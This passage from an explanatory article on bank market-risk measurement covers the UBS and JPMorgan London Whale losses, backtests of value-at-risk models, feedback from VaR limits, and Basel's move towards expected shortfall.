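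ES is an average of the worst losses, so a bank that calculates it directly from past prices cannot get a figure larger than the worst loss in the record. UBS had chosen its AMPS hedges to cover any loss that the price history suggested. If every past loss was smaller than the hedge, the hedged position lost nothing on any day in the record, and its VaR, ES and worst historical loss were all zero.

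A bank could instead fit a heavy tail to the same data to allow for losses larger than any observed. Suppose that the unhedged securities had a ten-day 99% VaR of 0.3% of their value, and that larger losses followed a Pareto tail with index 3. If a hedge covered losses up to 3% of their value, the $50 billion holding would have a VaR of zero and an ES of about $750,000. A much heavier tail, with an index of 1.5, would raise the ES to about $80 million. Unlike VaR, ES would be above zero, but both ES figures are far below a loss of $21.7 billion.

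The result changes if the bank builds its loss distribution from mortgage defaults instead of past prices. In the invented CDO, suppose there is a 0.5% chance that a housing slump within a year makes every pool lose 7%, and that otherwise the super senior tranche loses nothing. The 99% VaR of the hedged holding is still zero, because the chance of a loss is below 1%. The slump accounts for half of the worst 1% of cases and causes a loss of 41%, so the ES is about 21% of the holding, or more than $10 billion. Using ES would make a large difference here, but only because the model already included the slump.

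It is hard to see why UBS would have done so when it was rejecting harsher stress scenarios. Stressed calibration, a later remedy, would also have been difficult, because these securities had not been through an earlier crisis that could provide the data. Someone would have had to substitute another asset's crisis, and a bank that thought AAA mortgage tranches were like AAA corporate bonds might have chosen the wrong one.

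### Whether value-at-risk caused the losses

Reliance on VaR contributed to the losses. According to *UBS report lists failures in risk management*, the Shareholder Report called the investment bank's dependence on it "inappropriate". Because UBS controlled trading mainly through VaR and stress tests, a position with no measured VaR could grow with little to limit it. But most of the errors were in the inputs to the risk calculation. Staff mistook one kind of AAA security for another, relied on data from a short, calm period, and recorded thin hedges as complete. Any risk measure that used those inputs would have given a similar result.

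The Commission said no single factor explained the losses and put much of the blame on the bank's organisation. Staff had discussed limiting the growth of the balance sheet as early as 2005, but a risk committee rejected hard limits in March 2007, and the bank introduced them only in the middle of that year. Like the leverage check on LTCM, a limit on face value does not depend on ratings or correlations. A $10 billion cap on UBS's super senior holding would have limited its loss on that holding to $10 billion.

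Realistic funding charges could have had a similar effect. If the CDO desk had paid a rate that reflected how hard its assets might be to sell, the small margin on super senior tranches could have disappeared, along with the reason to buy them. Low funding charges would also explain why UBS chose to buy $20.8 billion of these tranches from others. A faulty risk measure allowed those purchases but did not by itself make them attractive.

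The Commission found no evidence that risk controllers had recognised the danger and deliberately ignored it, or that managers had knowingly taken incalculable risks solely for higher bonuses. The managers added to the holdings in the second quarter of 2007 and considered asking for higher limits to add more, which suggests they did not expect a collapse. The FCIC likewise concluded that the large CDO arrangers had believed their own models.

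UBS had received warnings about its mortgage securities, even though its belief in them was sincere. After the losses at Dillon Read Capital Management, its internal auditors told the risk committee that the tranches protecting an AAA CDO tranche could erode quickly. The committee asked for a closer review of the investment bank's positions, but received the results only after the crisis had begun. UBS's own analysts were also publishing evidence that subprime mortgages were getting worse, although they did not expect AAA securities to suffer. In its Shareholder Report, UBS admitted that its market risk controllers had not sufficiently "challenged" the CDO desk as the desk's holdings grew, Lanka Business Online reported. According to the Commission, traders pressed the controllers daily for quick decisions, and the controllers tended to keep their checks to a minimum.

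The Commission concluded that operating without balance-sheet limits was a legitimate business judgement, but that UBS broke the Swiss requirement of proper business conduct by failing to assess and restrict its super senior and similar positions. It took no action against the bank's current leaders.

In October 2008 the Swiss National Bank set up a fund to take over up to $60 billion of UBS's troubled securities, a limit later reduced to $39.1 billion, according to *UBS admits Sfr20.9 billion loss for 2008*. UBS had already told shareholders in its 2007 annual report that its investment bank would pay market-level rates for funding suited to the nature and liquidity of its positions, and would have limits on its balance sheet. Both changes apply to a holding even when its measured VaR is zero.

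## Daily losses against value-at-risk at large banks, 2007–09 and since

Other banks besides UBS had losses that exceeded their forecasts in the third quarter of 2007. Credit Suisse had seven exceptions at the 99% level, compared with two in the first half of the year, and the American investment bank Bear Stearns had ten at the 95% level after only one previously, FX Markets reported. A quarter has about 62 trading days, so an accurate model should produce about 0.6 exceptions at 99% and three at 95%.

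Part of the explanation is the method that most large banks use to calculate VaR, which reacts slowly when markets change.

### How historical simulation works

In historical simulation, a bank calculates what today's positions would have gained or lost on each day of a past window, given that day's changes in prices and interest rates. It then sorts these results and reads the VaR from the list. With 500 days, the 99% VaR is about the fifth-worst result. (Conventions differ, and the definition in the first section gives the sixth-worst, because five days lie beyond it.) The method needs no covariance matrix, because the past changes already reflect how prices moved together.

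The weakness of historical simulation is that it gives every day in the window the same weight, however old. The fifth-worst loss hardly changes until several new bad days have entered the list. If a bank's results follow a bell curve and their volatility suddenly doubles while its positions stay the same, the correct VaR doubles at once. The table compares the typical responses of historical simulation and the RiskMetrics rule, which gives today's squared return a weight of 6%.

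| Trading days since volatility doubled | Rise in VaR, historical simulation over 500 days | Rise in VaR, RiskMetrics rule |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8% | 77% |
| 60 | 26% | 98% |
| 125 | 51% | 100% |
| 250 | 77% | 100% |
| 500 | 100% | 100% |

On the first day after the change, the chance of an exception is 12% instead of 1%. In the first 60 days the bank can expect about six exceptions, while an accurate model would produce fewer than one. VaR is also slow to fall after a crash. The crash keeps its full weight for 500 days and then drops out of the window overnight, so VaR can fall sharply on a day when nothing has happened in the market.

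Banks' actual calculations were often slower than this. In *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk*, O'Brien and Szerszen (2014) reported that five large American banks used windows of one to five years, with an average of about three. Some updated their market data daily and others only once a quarter, and the average lag was about a month. A bad day might therefore not enter the calculation for weeks.

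### Five American banks before and after June 2007

O'Brien and Szerszen, who worked at the Federal Reserve Board, had confidential data from these banks on each day's trading profit or loss and the 99% VaR forecast for that day. The data began in the early 2000s for most of the banks and covered all the main events of the crisis. Three banks used standard historical simulation, one scaled it to give recent volatility more influence, and one fitted a probability distribution to market prices and simulated from that. O'Brien and Szerszen split the data at June 2007, when the market for new mortgage securities began to collapse. They numbered the banks and rescaled the amounts to hide the banks' identities.

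In the table, the actual 99% loss is the loss a bank exceeded on 1% of days in the period. A ratio of 1 means the bank's average VaR equalled that loss.

| Bank | Days with an exception, before June 2007 | Days with an exception, from June 2007 | Average VaR ÷ actual 99% loss, before | Average VaR ÷ actual 99% loss, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4% | 4.0% | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0 | 10.0% | 2.3 | 0.1 |
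| 3 | 0.1% | 3.4% | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 0 | 5.1% | 3.5 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 0 | 2.7% | – | 0.5 |

Before June 2007 the banks' VaRs were about twice as high as they needed to be, or more, and exceptions almost never happened. (The zero for bank 5 covers only the period from 2005.) From June 2007 every bank had exceptions on significantly more than the expected 1% of days. At these rates, banks 1, 2 and 4 would have had at least ten exceptions in 250 days, enough to put them in the red zone of the Basel backtest.

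Over the calm and crisis years combined, the exception rates of four of the five banks were not significantly different from 1%. A supervisor who counted exceptions over the whole record would have passed these models, although their VaR was too high for years and then far too low when the losses came. Backtesters therefore also check whether exceptions are independent of each other. O'Brien and Szerszen tested whether an exception makes another more likely the next day, and separately tested the length of the gaps between exceptions. Every bank failed over the full record, because almost all of its exceptions came in the crisis. During the crisis, exceptions clearly clustered at banks 1, 4 and 5 but not at bank 2, where they occurred on one day in ten throughout.

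VaR models looked cautious in the early years partly because banks' daily profit or loss included fees, commissions and interest, while VaR covered only changes in the value of positions. This extra income is usually positive, so it turned some losses that would have been exceptions into smaller losses or profits. It also reduced the number of exceptions during the crisis, so the models were probably even less accurate than the exception rates suggest. The Basel rules that took effect in 2013 exclude this income from backtests.

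At banks 1, 3 and 5, VaR roughly doubled and still gave some indication of the size of the next day's profit or loss. At banks 2 and 4, it stayed in a narrow range throughout and gave no significant indication. Bank 2's largest loss exceeded that day's VaR by about 38 times the bank's average crisis VaR. For bank 4, the multiple was about 26.

O'Brien and Szerszen also found that, during the crisis, the size of the banks' daily results changed from week to week, while their VaRs followed over months. Swings lasting less than a quarter accounted for 80% to 98% of the variation in the size of the results, but only 10% to 22% of the variation in the VaRs.

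### Forecasts that react faster

For comparison, O'Brien and Szerszen calculated VaR with a GARCH model (generalised autoregressive conditional heteroscedasticity), which forecasts volatility from its own recent past:

$$\sigma_{t+1}^2 = b_0 + b_1\sigma_t^2 + b_2\varepsilon_t^2$$

Here εₜ is today's result minus the expected one, and σₜ is the volatility forecast for today. The RiskMetrics rule is the special case with b₀ = 0, b₁ = 0.94 and b₂ = 0.06. A GARCH model estimates the three numbers from data, and b₀ normally pulls volatility back towards a long-run level. O'Brien and Szerszen estimated the model every day from the previous two years of each bank's trading results, without any information about its positions.

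Before June 2007, GARCH forecasts that used a normal distribution had exception rates between 0.7% and 1.1%, close to the correct 1%. In the crisis their rates were between 2.4% and 3.4%. This was still too high, but the average across the banks was 3.1%, compared with 5.0% for the banks' own models. Most of the improvement came from bank 2, where the rate was 3.4% instead of 10%, and bank 4, where it was 2.4% instead of 5.1%. Bank 5's own model did slightly better than GARCH. Exceptions under GARCH clustered significantly only at bank 4.

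The paper also applies plain historical simulation to the banks' past results. Its average exception rate in the crisis was 4.5%, so it did about as well as the banks' own models even though it ignored everything the banks knew about their current positions. That knowledge still had some value, since at banks 3 and 5 the bank's VaR was a better guide than GARCH to the size of the next day's profit or loss.

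GARCH overreacted, because a single very large loss raises its volatility forecast for weeks, even if the following days are quiet. At bank 2, GARCH VaR averaged more than four times the bank's own VaR during the crisis and had almost no correlation with the size of the next day's result. Some of its better coverage therefore came from staying high after each shock rather than from rising at the right times.

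Replacing the normal distribution with heavier-tailed alternatives cut exceptions at banks 1, 3 and 5 but increased them at banks 2 and 4, which had the most extreme losses. Under one of these alternatives, extreme losses counted as ordinary draws from a very heavy tail, so they did not raise the volatility forecast much, even though more large losses followed.

O'Brien and Szerszen suggested that a bank could revalue its current positions over past days, as in historical simulation, and then apply a GARCH forecast to the resulting series of gains and losses. This would give a better value-at-risk figure for the whole bank, but it would not show which desk was taking the risk, so managers would still need more detailed models.

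They also estimated ES, using a GARCH model with a heavy tail fitted to each bank's results. Before June 2007, the average loss on exception days was 1% to 19% larger than the ES forecast for those days. In the crisis it was 20% to 36% larger at four banks and 83% larger at bank 4. ES forecasts were high on average over the crisis, but too low on the days when losses exceeded VaR. Estimates also varied much more between methods in the crisis. For bank 2, average ES estimates ranged from 0.15 to 0.22 before the crisis and from 3.0 to 10.0 during it, in the study's rescaled units. Two years of data contain too few tail losses to show which estimate is right.

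### The 25-standard-deviation days

In August 2007 Goldman Sachs said that GEO, its best-known hedge fund, was down 27% for the year. David Viniar, its chief financial officer, told the Financial Times that the bank had seen "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row".

Dowd, Cotter and colleagues (2008), in *How Unlucky is 25-Sigma?*, took the remark literally and calculated how often such days should happen if losses follow a bell curve:

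| Size of daily loss, in standard deviations | Expected frequency |
|---|---|
| 3 | once in about 3 years |
| 4 | once in 126 years |
| 5 | once in about 14,000 years |
| 6 | once in about 4 million years |
| 25 | once in about 1.3 × 10¹³⁵ years |

Some commentators had said that Goldman's losses should happen once in 100,000 years. A loss of between five and six standard deviations is that rare, so they understated how rare the claimed losses would be by some 130 orders of magnitude. Dowd and colleagues asked whether investors would prefer managers who were incredibly unlucky or just incompetent.

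In a footnote, "How Unlucky Is 25-Sigma?" grants that real losses have fatter tails than the bell curve, but argues that even moving the decimal point in the odds a hundred places would make no practical difference. This dismisses the fat-tail defence too quickly, because the difference depends on how heavy the tail is. Under a Student's t distribution with a tail index of 3, a common choice for daily market returns, a 25-standard-deviation loss happens about once in 300 years. A large bank with many funds and markets could well meet one.

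Heavy tails alone cannot explain several such days in a row if each day's result is independent of the last. The better explanation is that volatility had risen but estimates of it had not. If the standard deviation is estimated from quiet years, an ordinary day's result in a crisis will be many standard deviations from the mean. At Bank 2 in the Federal Reserve study, the largest loss exceeded VaR by about 14 times the standard deviation of the bank's daily results during the crisis, or about 220 times the standard deviation before June 2007.

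In January 2015, Switzerland stopped holding down the value of the franc. Viniar's successor, Harvey Schwartz, similarly called it a "20-plus standard deviation" event, according to the economist John Kay. While a central bank holds an exchange rate in place, the rate barely moves, so its past volatility is almost no guide to what happens when the policy ends.

### Shared limits and forced sales

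Slow forecasts leave a bank exposed, but fast ones such as GARCH cause problems if many banks use them. Daníelsson, a critic of Basel II in 2001, had argued that banks' trading helps to cause the risk that their models measure. *The impact of risk regulation on price dynamics* (Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand, 2004) presented a mathematical model of this argument. In its simulations, prices were lower on average and volatility was higher when traders had to obey a VaR limit.

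Their later work compares the process to the swaying of the Millennium Bridge, a footbridge in London. A gust of wind moved the bridge slightly, and pedestrians pushed it further by all shifting their weight at the same moment to keep their balance. The bridge kept swaying after the wind had dropped.

*Endogenous and Systemic Risk* (Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand, 2013) models a market with two groups of traders. Financial institutions care only about expected profit, but their VaR may not exceed their capital. Outside investors buy more of an asset as its price falls. When bad news lowers prices, the institutions lose capital and must sell assets to bring VaR back within the limit. The outside investors will buy these assets only at a lower price. That reduces the institutions' capital further and raises measured volatility, so the institutions must sell again. Because the institutions in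 the model are not averse to risk, any amplification of the initial price fall comes from the VaR limit.

The model gives an exact formula for volatility:

$$\sigma = \sigma_0\, w\, e^{-w}\, \mathrm{Ei}(w)$$

Here σ₀ is the volatility that news alone would cause, w is the size of the outside investors relative to the institutions' capital, and Ei is the exponential integral function. When the institutions are well capitalised and w is 0.5, volatility is only 14% of σ₀ because the institutions absorb most shocks. At w = 1 it is 70%. If the institutions then lose two thirds of their capital, w rises to 3 and volatility roughly doubles to 148% of σ₀. With no capital left, they cannot trade, and volatility returns to σ₀.

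Measured risk is therefore lowest when institutions have the most capital and are building the largest positions. In a version with several assets, the prices of unrelated assets start to fall together when capital is short, because the same institutions are selling all of them. The price gaps LTCM traded on widened together in 1998 in much the same way.

The evidence on whether VaR limits drove sales in 2007–08 is mixed. O'Brien and Szerszen found that the banks' VaRs moved together in the crisis, with correlations between 0.58 and 0.82, while some pairs had been unrelated before it. The VaRs were correlated because they all rose slowly over many months, not because they reacted at once to the same market shocks. O'Brien and Szerszen doubted that such a slow rise could set off the rapid selling in the model.

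Selling assets lowers a bank's VaR, so a flat VaR could in principle hide a wave of sales. The exception rates make this unlikely to be the full explanation, since losses stayed far too large for the forecasts. A more serious weakness in the evidence is that a VaR limit can force sales even when VaR does not rise, because losses reduce the capital that VaR is compared with. Lenders can also force sales by demanding more collateral, as Danielsson and colleagues mention, and banks' VaR data would not show this. The study therefore weakens the claim that fast-moving VaR models at large banks drove the crisis, but it does not refute the wider argument about forced selling.

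### Exceptions since 2009

O'Brien and Szerszeń (2017), in *An evaluation of bank measures for market risk*, extended their work to the years after the crisis and found that the banks' VaR was again too high, while GARCH forecasts were mostly unbiased. Tran and Tran, in *Value-at-risk and the global financial crisis*, found the same pattern at seven large international banks, although some of these had overstated VaR even during the crisis. They attributed the overstatement to the banks' choice of models. Historical simulation could explain part of it, since a bank with a three-year window would have kept the losses of autumn 2008 in its data until autumn 2011.

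American banks publish their exceptions every quarter. The counts below come from two Risk.net articles, *Market knee-jerks keep VAR models on their toes* and *US banks notch most VAR overshoots since pandemic*.

| Period | Exceptions per quarter at American banks |
|---|---|
| First quarter of 2020 | 207 |
| Second quarter of 2020 to third quarter of 2021 | at most 7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2021 to first quarter of 2023 | 10 to 30 |
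| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 15 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 34 |

At the end of 2024 the group had 34 banks, including American units of foreign banks. Accurate models at all 34 would produce a total of about 21 exceptions a quarter. The 10 to 30 exceptions a quarter in 2021–23, when inflation and the war in Ukraine unsettled markets, were roughly in line with that. The preceding quarters had seven or fewer each, which suggests that VaR was too high after the losses of March 2020 had entered the banks' windows. But a normal total can include individual banks with too many exceptions. JP Morgan alone had eight in the fourth quarter of 2021, according to Global Trading's *Goldman lost $687m on two days during August turmoil*.

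The 207 exceptions in early 2020 were about ten times the expected number. Bank of America had seven of them, according to *Bank of America, BNY Mellon incur VAR breaches*, more than ten times the number expected for one bank in a quarter. Regulators largely disregarded the exceptions because of the emergency. Penalties would have raised banks' required capital during a crisis, when, according to the feedback argument, higher requirements do the most damage.

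Lynch, Hasan and Siddique (2023), in *Evaluating Banks' Value-at-Risk Models during the COVID-19 Crisis*, also tested VaR models in the pandemic, using finer data from regulatory records for individual trading desks. If a VaR model takes account of all available information, nothing known beforehand should help to predict an exception. They found that exceptions in the previous ten business days did help, as did the level of the VIX, an index of the volatility that investors expect in American shares. Exceptions still came in clusters more than a decade after the financial crisis, and the link with recent exceptions was stronger in the pandemic than in 2019. No single market factor accounted for the exceptions, so the banks had no obvious missing price or interest rate to add to their models.

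In August 2024, a 12% fall in Japanese shares spread to other markets, and Goldman Sachs lost $407 million on one day and $280 million on another. Its one-day VaR averaged $158 million that quarter, so the larger loss was about two and a half times that average. The bank's trading revenue for the quarter was still $5.5 billion.

The 34 exceptions in the second quarter of 2025 followed President Trump's announcement of tariffs on 2 April. Global Trading's *JP Morgan slapped with capital penalty* reported that Goldman had two, with losses of $153 million and $142 million, and that JP Morgan lost a combined $188 million on two days. JP Morgan's losses exceeded VaR by up to 50%, according to *Double VAR breach in Q2 adds $4.1bn to JP Morgan's market RWAs*. They were its fifth and sixth exceptions in nine months, which raised its capital multiplier from 3 to 3.5. People close to the bank pointed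 out that the increase was automatic. In Europe, *BNPP, Deutsche among EU banks hit by VAR breaches in April* recorded two exceptions each at BNP Paribas and Deutsche Bank that month. Deutsche's total over 250 days reached four, one short of the yellow zone.

In the first quarter of 2026, Goldman had three more exceptions, while JP Morgan and Bank of America had two each. Goldman's multiplier rose above 3 for the first time in more than a decade, according to *Wall Street giants rack up VAR breaches*.

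## JPMorgan's change of model in 2012 and the problem of a metric used as a limit

In January 2012 JPMorgan, the bank that had popularised VaR in the 1990s, changed the model that calculated VaR for one of its portfolios. The new model cut the reported figure by about half, although the positions were the same. The portfolio later lost about $6 billion.

JPMorgan published one of the two main accounts, the *Report of JPMorgan Chase & Co. Management Task Force Regarding 2012 CIO Losses*, in January 2013. The US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published the other, *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades*, that March.

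### The position

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office (CIO) invested deposits that the bank had not lent out. One of its holdings, the Synthetic Credit Portfolio, consisted of credit default swaps, a form of insurance in which the buyer pays a regular fee and the seller pays out if a company defaults on its debts. The bank had started the portfolio to protect itself against a wave of defaults.

In late 2011 senior managers asked the office to use less regulatory capital. Selling positions would have been expensive, so the traders mostly added new ones meant to offset the old. They sold large amounts of protection on indexes of financially sound companies, which brought in fees, and kept the protection they held on weaker companies. According to the Senate report, the portfolio's net face value rose from $4 billion at the start of 2011 to $51 billion at the end of that year and $157 billion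 by the end of March 2012. Other traders noticed the size of the trades and nicknamed the London trader behind them, Bruno Iksil, the London Whale.

### How the VaR figure changed

The office had a limit of $95 million on its one-day VaR, which the bank calculated at the 95% level. The two reports and the bank's published results give this sequence:

| Date in 2012 | Event | The office's VaR |
|---|---|---|
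| Mid-January | The office exceeds its limit and pushes the whole bank over its own limit of $125 million | above $95 million |
| 23 January | Jamie Dimon, the chief executive, approves a temporary bank-wide limit of $140 million | |
| End of January | Last figure from the old model | $132 million |
| End of January | First figure from the new model | $66 million |
| 13 April | The bank publishes the first-quarter average, using the new model | $67 million |
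| 10 May | The bank returns to the old model and corrects the first-quarter average | $129 million |

The corrected average was more than a third above the office's limit, so under the old model the traders would have had to reduce the portfolio or ask for a much higher limit. Instead they tripled its net face value.

The traders thought, with some reason, that the old model overstated their risk. It treated the portfolio's value as moving in proportion to market prices and made little allowance for the hedges. But the task force found that the new model ran on Excel spreadsheets, with staff copying data between them by hand, and that the bank's model reviewers had approved it after only limited testing.

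One spreadsheet also miscalculated changes in rates by dividing the difference between the new and old values by their sum instead of their average. If a rate rises from 1.00% to 1.10%, the relative change is 0.10/1.05, or 9.5%, but the spreadsheet's method gives 0.10/2.10, or 4.8%. Since the sum of two numbers is twice their average, the mistake halved every change it affected. The task force said this probably lowered VaR but could not tell by how much, because it did not know whether the mistake affected every instrument. The same mistake would have halved ES as well.

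### The loss and the other warnings

On 10 May the bank disclosed a loss of about $2 billion since the start of the second quarter, according to an order by the SEC, the American securities regulator. The loss grew as the bank tried to reduce the portfolio, reaching $4.4 billion for the quarter and at least $6.2 billion by the end of the year.

The old model was better than the new one, but it did not indicate a loss of this size either. Under a bell curve, a one-day VaR of $129 million at 95% implies a daily standard deviation of about $78 million. Multiplying by the square root of 63, the number of trading days in a quarter, gives about $620 million, and the second-quarter loss was seven times as large. The square-root rule assumes that losses are independent from day to day. JPMorgan's were not, because it held so much of the market in some indexes that its own attempts to sell moved prices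 against it, and other traders knew it needed to sell.

Other measures did show warning signs. The Senate report counted more than 330 breaches of the office's risk limits and advisory thresholds in the first four months of 2012. In April, the office exceeded its limit on sensitivity to a small change in credit spreads (the extra interest that risky borrowers pay) by more than 1,000%. Regulators also required the bank to calculate the Comprehensive Risk Measure, which estimated the loss over a year at the 99.9% level. In early 2012 the estimate was $6.3 billion, almost exactly the eventual loss. A senior risk manager in the office dismissed the result as "garbage".

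The London Whale loss is hard to blame on VaR alone, because the bank also had a statistic that measured losses far into the tail and gave a figure of about the right size, but no one was obliged to act on it. The VaR limit breach had gone to the chief executive, and the Chief Investment Office got back under that limit by changing the model.

### How a trader can lower VaR by adding risk

Traders can also lower VaR without changing the model, by choosing positions whose losses fall beyond the threshold. Suppose a trader has a limit of 10 on 99% VaR and holds a portfolio that loses 12 on 2.5% of days and 30 on another 0.5%, when markets crash. The portfolio's VaR is 12, so the trader must reduce it to meet the limit.

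The trader buys insurance that pays 4 on each bad day. Its fair price is 2.5% of 4, or 0.10 a day. To pay for it, the trader sells insurance that pays 20 on each crash day and has the same fair price.

| | Share of days | Loss before | Loss after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary days | 97% | 0 | 0 |
| Bad days | 2.5% | 12 | 8 |
| Crash days | 0.5% | 30 | 50 |
| Mean loss | | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 99% VaR | | 12 | 8 |
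| 99% ES | | 21 | 29 |

The trader now meets the limit, although the worst loss has risen by two thirds. A backtest would not reveal the change, because losses exceed VaR on 0.5% of days both before and after. Crash insurance often sells for more than its fair price, because buyers need the money most in a crash. When it does, the trade also makes a profit on most days. At twice the fair price, the trader would collect 0.20 a day for the insurance sold and pay 0.10 for the insurance bought.

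An ES limit would block this trade, since ES rises from 21 to 29, but it would not block every version. If the trader instead sold insurance that paid out 200 on a tenth of the crash days, the price would still be 0.10, and VaR and ES would still be 8 and 29, but the worst loss would be 230.

### What an investor under a VaR limit would choose

A trader does not have to be trying to cheat for this to happen. Basak and Shapiro (2001), in *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management*, worked out what a rational investor would do under such a limit. The investor wants the highest expected utility (satisfaction from wealth, where each extra dollar matters less than the last) at some future date T. The limit requires that wealth on that date, W(T), stays above a floor F with high probability:

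$$P(W(T) \ge F) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

With α = 1 there is no limit, and with α = 0 the investor must stay above the floor in every case, which is called portfolio insurance. A VaR limit sets α between 0 and 1.

The answer depends on what it costs to have money in each possible state of the world. Let ξ be the price today of one unit of wealth in a state, divided by the probability of that state. In the model, ξ is high when the stock market has done badly, so wealth in the worst states is the most expensive to secure. The best plan is

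$$W(T) = \begin{cases} I(y\xi) & \text{if } \xi < \xi_1 \\ F & \text{if } \xi_1 \le \xi < \xi_2 \\ I(y\xi) & \text{if } \xi \ge \xi_2 \end{cases}$$

The function I is the inverse of marginal utility, so it assigns less wealth to states where wealth costs more. The number y is set so that the plan costs exactly the investor's starting wealth. In good states, where ξ is below ξ₁, the investor behaves much like someone without a limit. Between ξ₁ and ξ₂, the investor buys enough insurance to stay exactly at the floor. Beyond ξ₂, the investor buys no insurance, and wealth jumps from the floor to well below it.

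The cut-off ξ₂ is set so that the uninsured states have a total probability of exactly α, so it does not depend on the investor's wealth or taste for risk. Every investor under the same limit therefore leaves the same states uninsured, the worst ones. Insuring the middle range costs money, which raises y and leaves the investor with less in the worst states than an investor without a limit would have.

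A small invented example shows the size of the effect. An investor with 100 and logarithmic utility (a standard choice, for which I(x) = 1/x) faces three states. One unit of wealth in the good state costs 0.55 today, compared with 0.40 in the poor state and 0.05 in the worst. Divided by the probability of each state, those prices are about 0.70, 2 and 5.

| Wealth at the end | Good state (79%) | Poor state (20%) | Worst state (1%) |
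|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 144 | 50 | 20 |
| 99% VaR of at most 10 | 115 | 90 | 16 |
| Expected-loss limit | 115 | 88 | 35 |
| Portfolio insurance | 108 | 90 | 90 |

The VaR limit cuts the 99% VaR from 50 to 10 but raises the loss in the worst state from 80 to 84, because the investor gives up wealth in the other two states to limit the loss in the poor state.

### A limit on expected losses

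Basak and Shapiro proposed limiting the expected size of losses below the floor instead of their probability. They weighted each loss by its state price, so the limit applies to what it would cost today to insure all the shortfalls. In the example, an investor under the VaR limit ends 74 below the floor of 90 in the worst state, and insuring that shortfall would cost 0.05 × 74 = 3.7. The expected-loss limit in the table is also 3.7, but the investor can spread it over the poor and worst states. The loss in the poor state rises from 10 to 12, and the loss in the worst state falls from 84 to 65.

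This result holds generally in their model. Losses are smaller under the expected-loss limit than with no limit, whereas large losses are bigger under a VaR limit. For reasonable parameter values, expected losses could be several times larger under the VaR limit than under the expected-loss limit.

The result favours ES over VaR, but it relies on a measure that, unlike the ES in the banking rules, uses a floor and state prices. In the example, a 99% ES limit would apply only to the worst state, so the investor could still lose 50 in the poor one.

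### How far the result depends on the model

Basak and Shapiro assume that the investor can insure against losses in any market state at a known price and trade continuously, that prices never jump, and that the investor knows the true probabilities. For their main result, they also assume that the VaR limit covers the same period as the investment. A bank usually recalculates VaR every day, so it could notice a trader taking on more risk along the way. In the model, the largest deviation occurs while it is unclear whether the investor will end above the floor. The investor then buys many shares in the hope of a recovery and accepts large losses if none comes.

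In *Value-at-risk-based risk management in a jump-diffusion model*, Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2013) dropped the assumption that prices move smoothly. They found that when prices can jump, an investor under a VaR limit moves closer to portfolio insurance, which eases the problem that Basak and Shapiro identified. But an investor who ignores or underestimates the risk of jumps will break the VaR limit, so the result offers little reassurance about a bank with a poor model of rare events.

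Models also differ on how VaR limits affect the whole market, where shared limits can force sales. Basak and Shapiro found that investors with VaR limits make share prices more volatile in falling markets and less volatile in rising ones. Berkelaar, Cumperayot and Kouwenberg extended their model in *The effect of VaR-based risk management on asset prices* and found that such investors tend to reduce volatility, though in some cases they make extreme losses more likely.

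None of these models describes what happened at JPMorgan, where the people subject to the limit helped replace the model that measured their risk. In Basak and Shapiro's model, the probabilities are correct and the investor obeys the limit. The harm comes only from what the limit leaves out, so a more accurate risk model would not prevent it.

### Controls other than a better statistic

JPMorgan Chase's first published findings were mostly about conduct. Its *CIO Task Force Update* (July 2012) said that the office's "judgment, execution and escalation" had been poor in the first quarter, and that scrutiny had not kept pace with the portfolio's growing complexity. The full report recommended stronger and more independent risk staff, stricter model review, and more detailed limits, including limits on concentrated positions.

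Gandel (2013) objected in a Fortune column, *JPMorgan's London Whale review*, that the bank was judging itself. He noted that the task force described its views on Dimon as consistent with the conclusions Dimon had already reached. The report did say that Dimon could have better tested what others told him and bore some responsibility. The remedies have some outside support, since JPMorgan Chase said in a filing that many of the actions in the orders it agreed with the Federal Reserve and the OCC in January 2013 matched the task force's recommendations.

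The Senate subcommittee directed its recommendations mainly at regulators. It wanted them to require banks to document, when making each hedge, what it protects against and how they will test whether it works. The office would have had difficulty meeting this requirement, because it described a rapidly growing bet as protection. The subcommittee also wanted regulators to collect regular profit and loss data on large derivatives portfolios and tighten the rules for valuing them. The bank had to increase its first-quarter loss on the portfolio by $660 million because the traders had valued their positions too favourably.

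The subcommittee also recommended that regulators investigate large or repeated limit breaches, and any new model that substantially lowered a bank's measured risk. A fall in VaR from $132 million to $66 million with no change in positions would have qualified. An investigation at the end of January would have come while the portfolio was much smaller than it was two months later.

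## How Basel moved from value-at-risk to expected shortfall, 2009–2026

In July 2009 the Basel Committee issued Basel 2.5, which kept VaR and added a second VaR based on a year of crisis prices. The Committee then spent ten years on a full replacement, the Fundamental Review of the Trading Book (FRTB), which uses ES instead of VaR. (The trading book is the set of instruments a bank holds for short-term profit.) By December 2026 the new rules applied in Canada, Japan and Switzerland, but hardly any large bank there used an ES model.

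### Basel 2.5 and the stressed year

The second figure, stressed VaR, applies the price changes of a past crisis to the bank's current positions. Like the ordinary VaR, it covers ten days at the 99% level, but the data come from twelve consecutive months of severe stress, such as 2008. Required capital became the sum of two terms:

$$K = \max\left(\mathrm{VaR}_{t-1},\ 3\,\overline{\mathrm{VaR}}\right) + \max\left(\mathrm{sVaR}_{t-1},\ 3\,\overline{\mathrm{sVaR}}\right)$$

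sVaR is stressed VaR, t − 1 is the previous day, and a bar marks the average over the preceding sixty business days. The first term is the 1996 charge. Both multipliers could rise above 3 if the model had too many exceptions.

For the $100 million holding with a daily volatility of 1%, the 1996 charge was about $22 million. If the same holding had a volatility of 3% in 2008, the stressed term adds $66 million, for a total of $88 million. When a new crisis pushes current volatility up to 3%, the total rises by half to $132 million, whereas the 1996 charge alone would have tripled. Basel 2.5 therefore made banks hold more capital in calm years, so that their requirement rose by a smaller proportion in a crisis.

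The package also added charges for credit losses. One covered defaults and downgrades of traded bonds over a year at the 99.9% confidence level. Another was the Comprehensive Risk Measure. In 2012, a JPMorgan risk manager dismissed the measure's $6.3 billion result.

Like VaR, stressed VaR ignores the size of losses beyond its threshold. If portfolio B from the first section loses 1,000 on one day in a thousand in the stressed data too, its stressed VaR is 10, the same as portfolio A's. The sum of VaR and stressed VaR is also hard to interpret, because it counts the same positions twice and corresponds to no particular loss. The Basel Committee's *The market risk framework* (2019), a short guide to the later reform, describes Basel 2.5 as a stop-gap.

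### Why the Committee gave up value-at-risk

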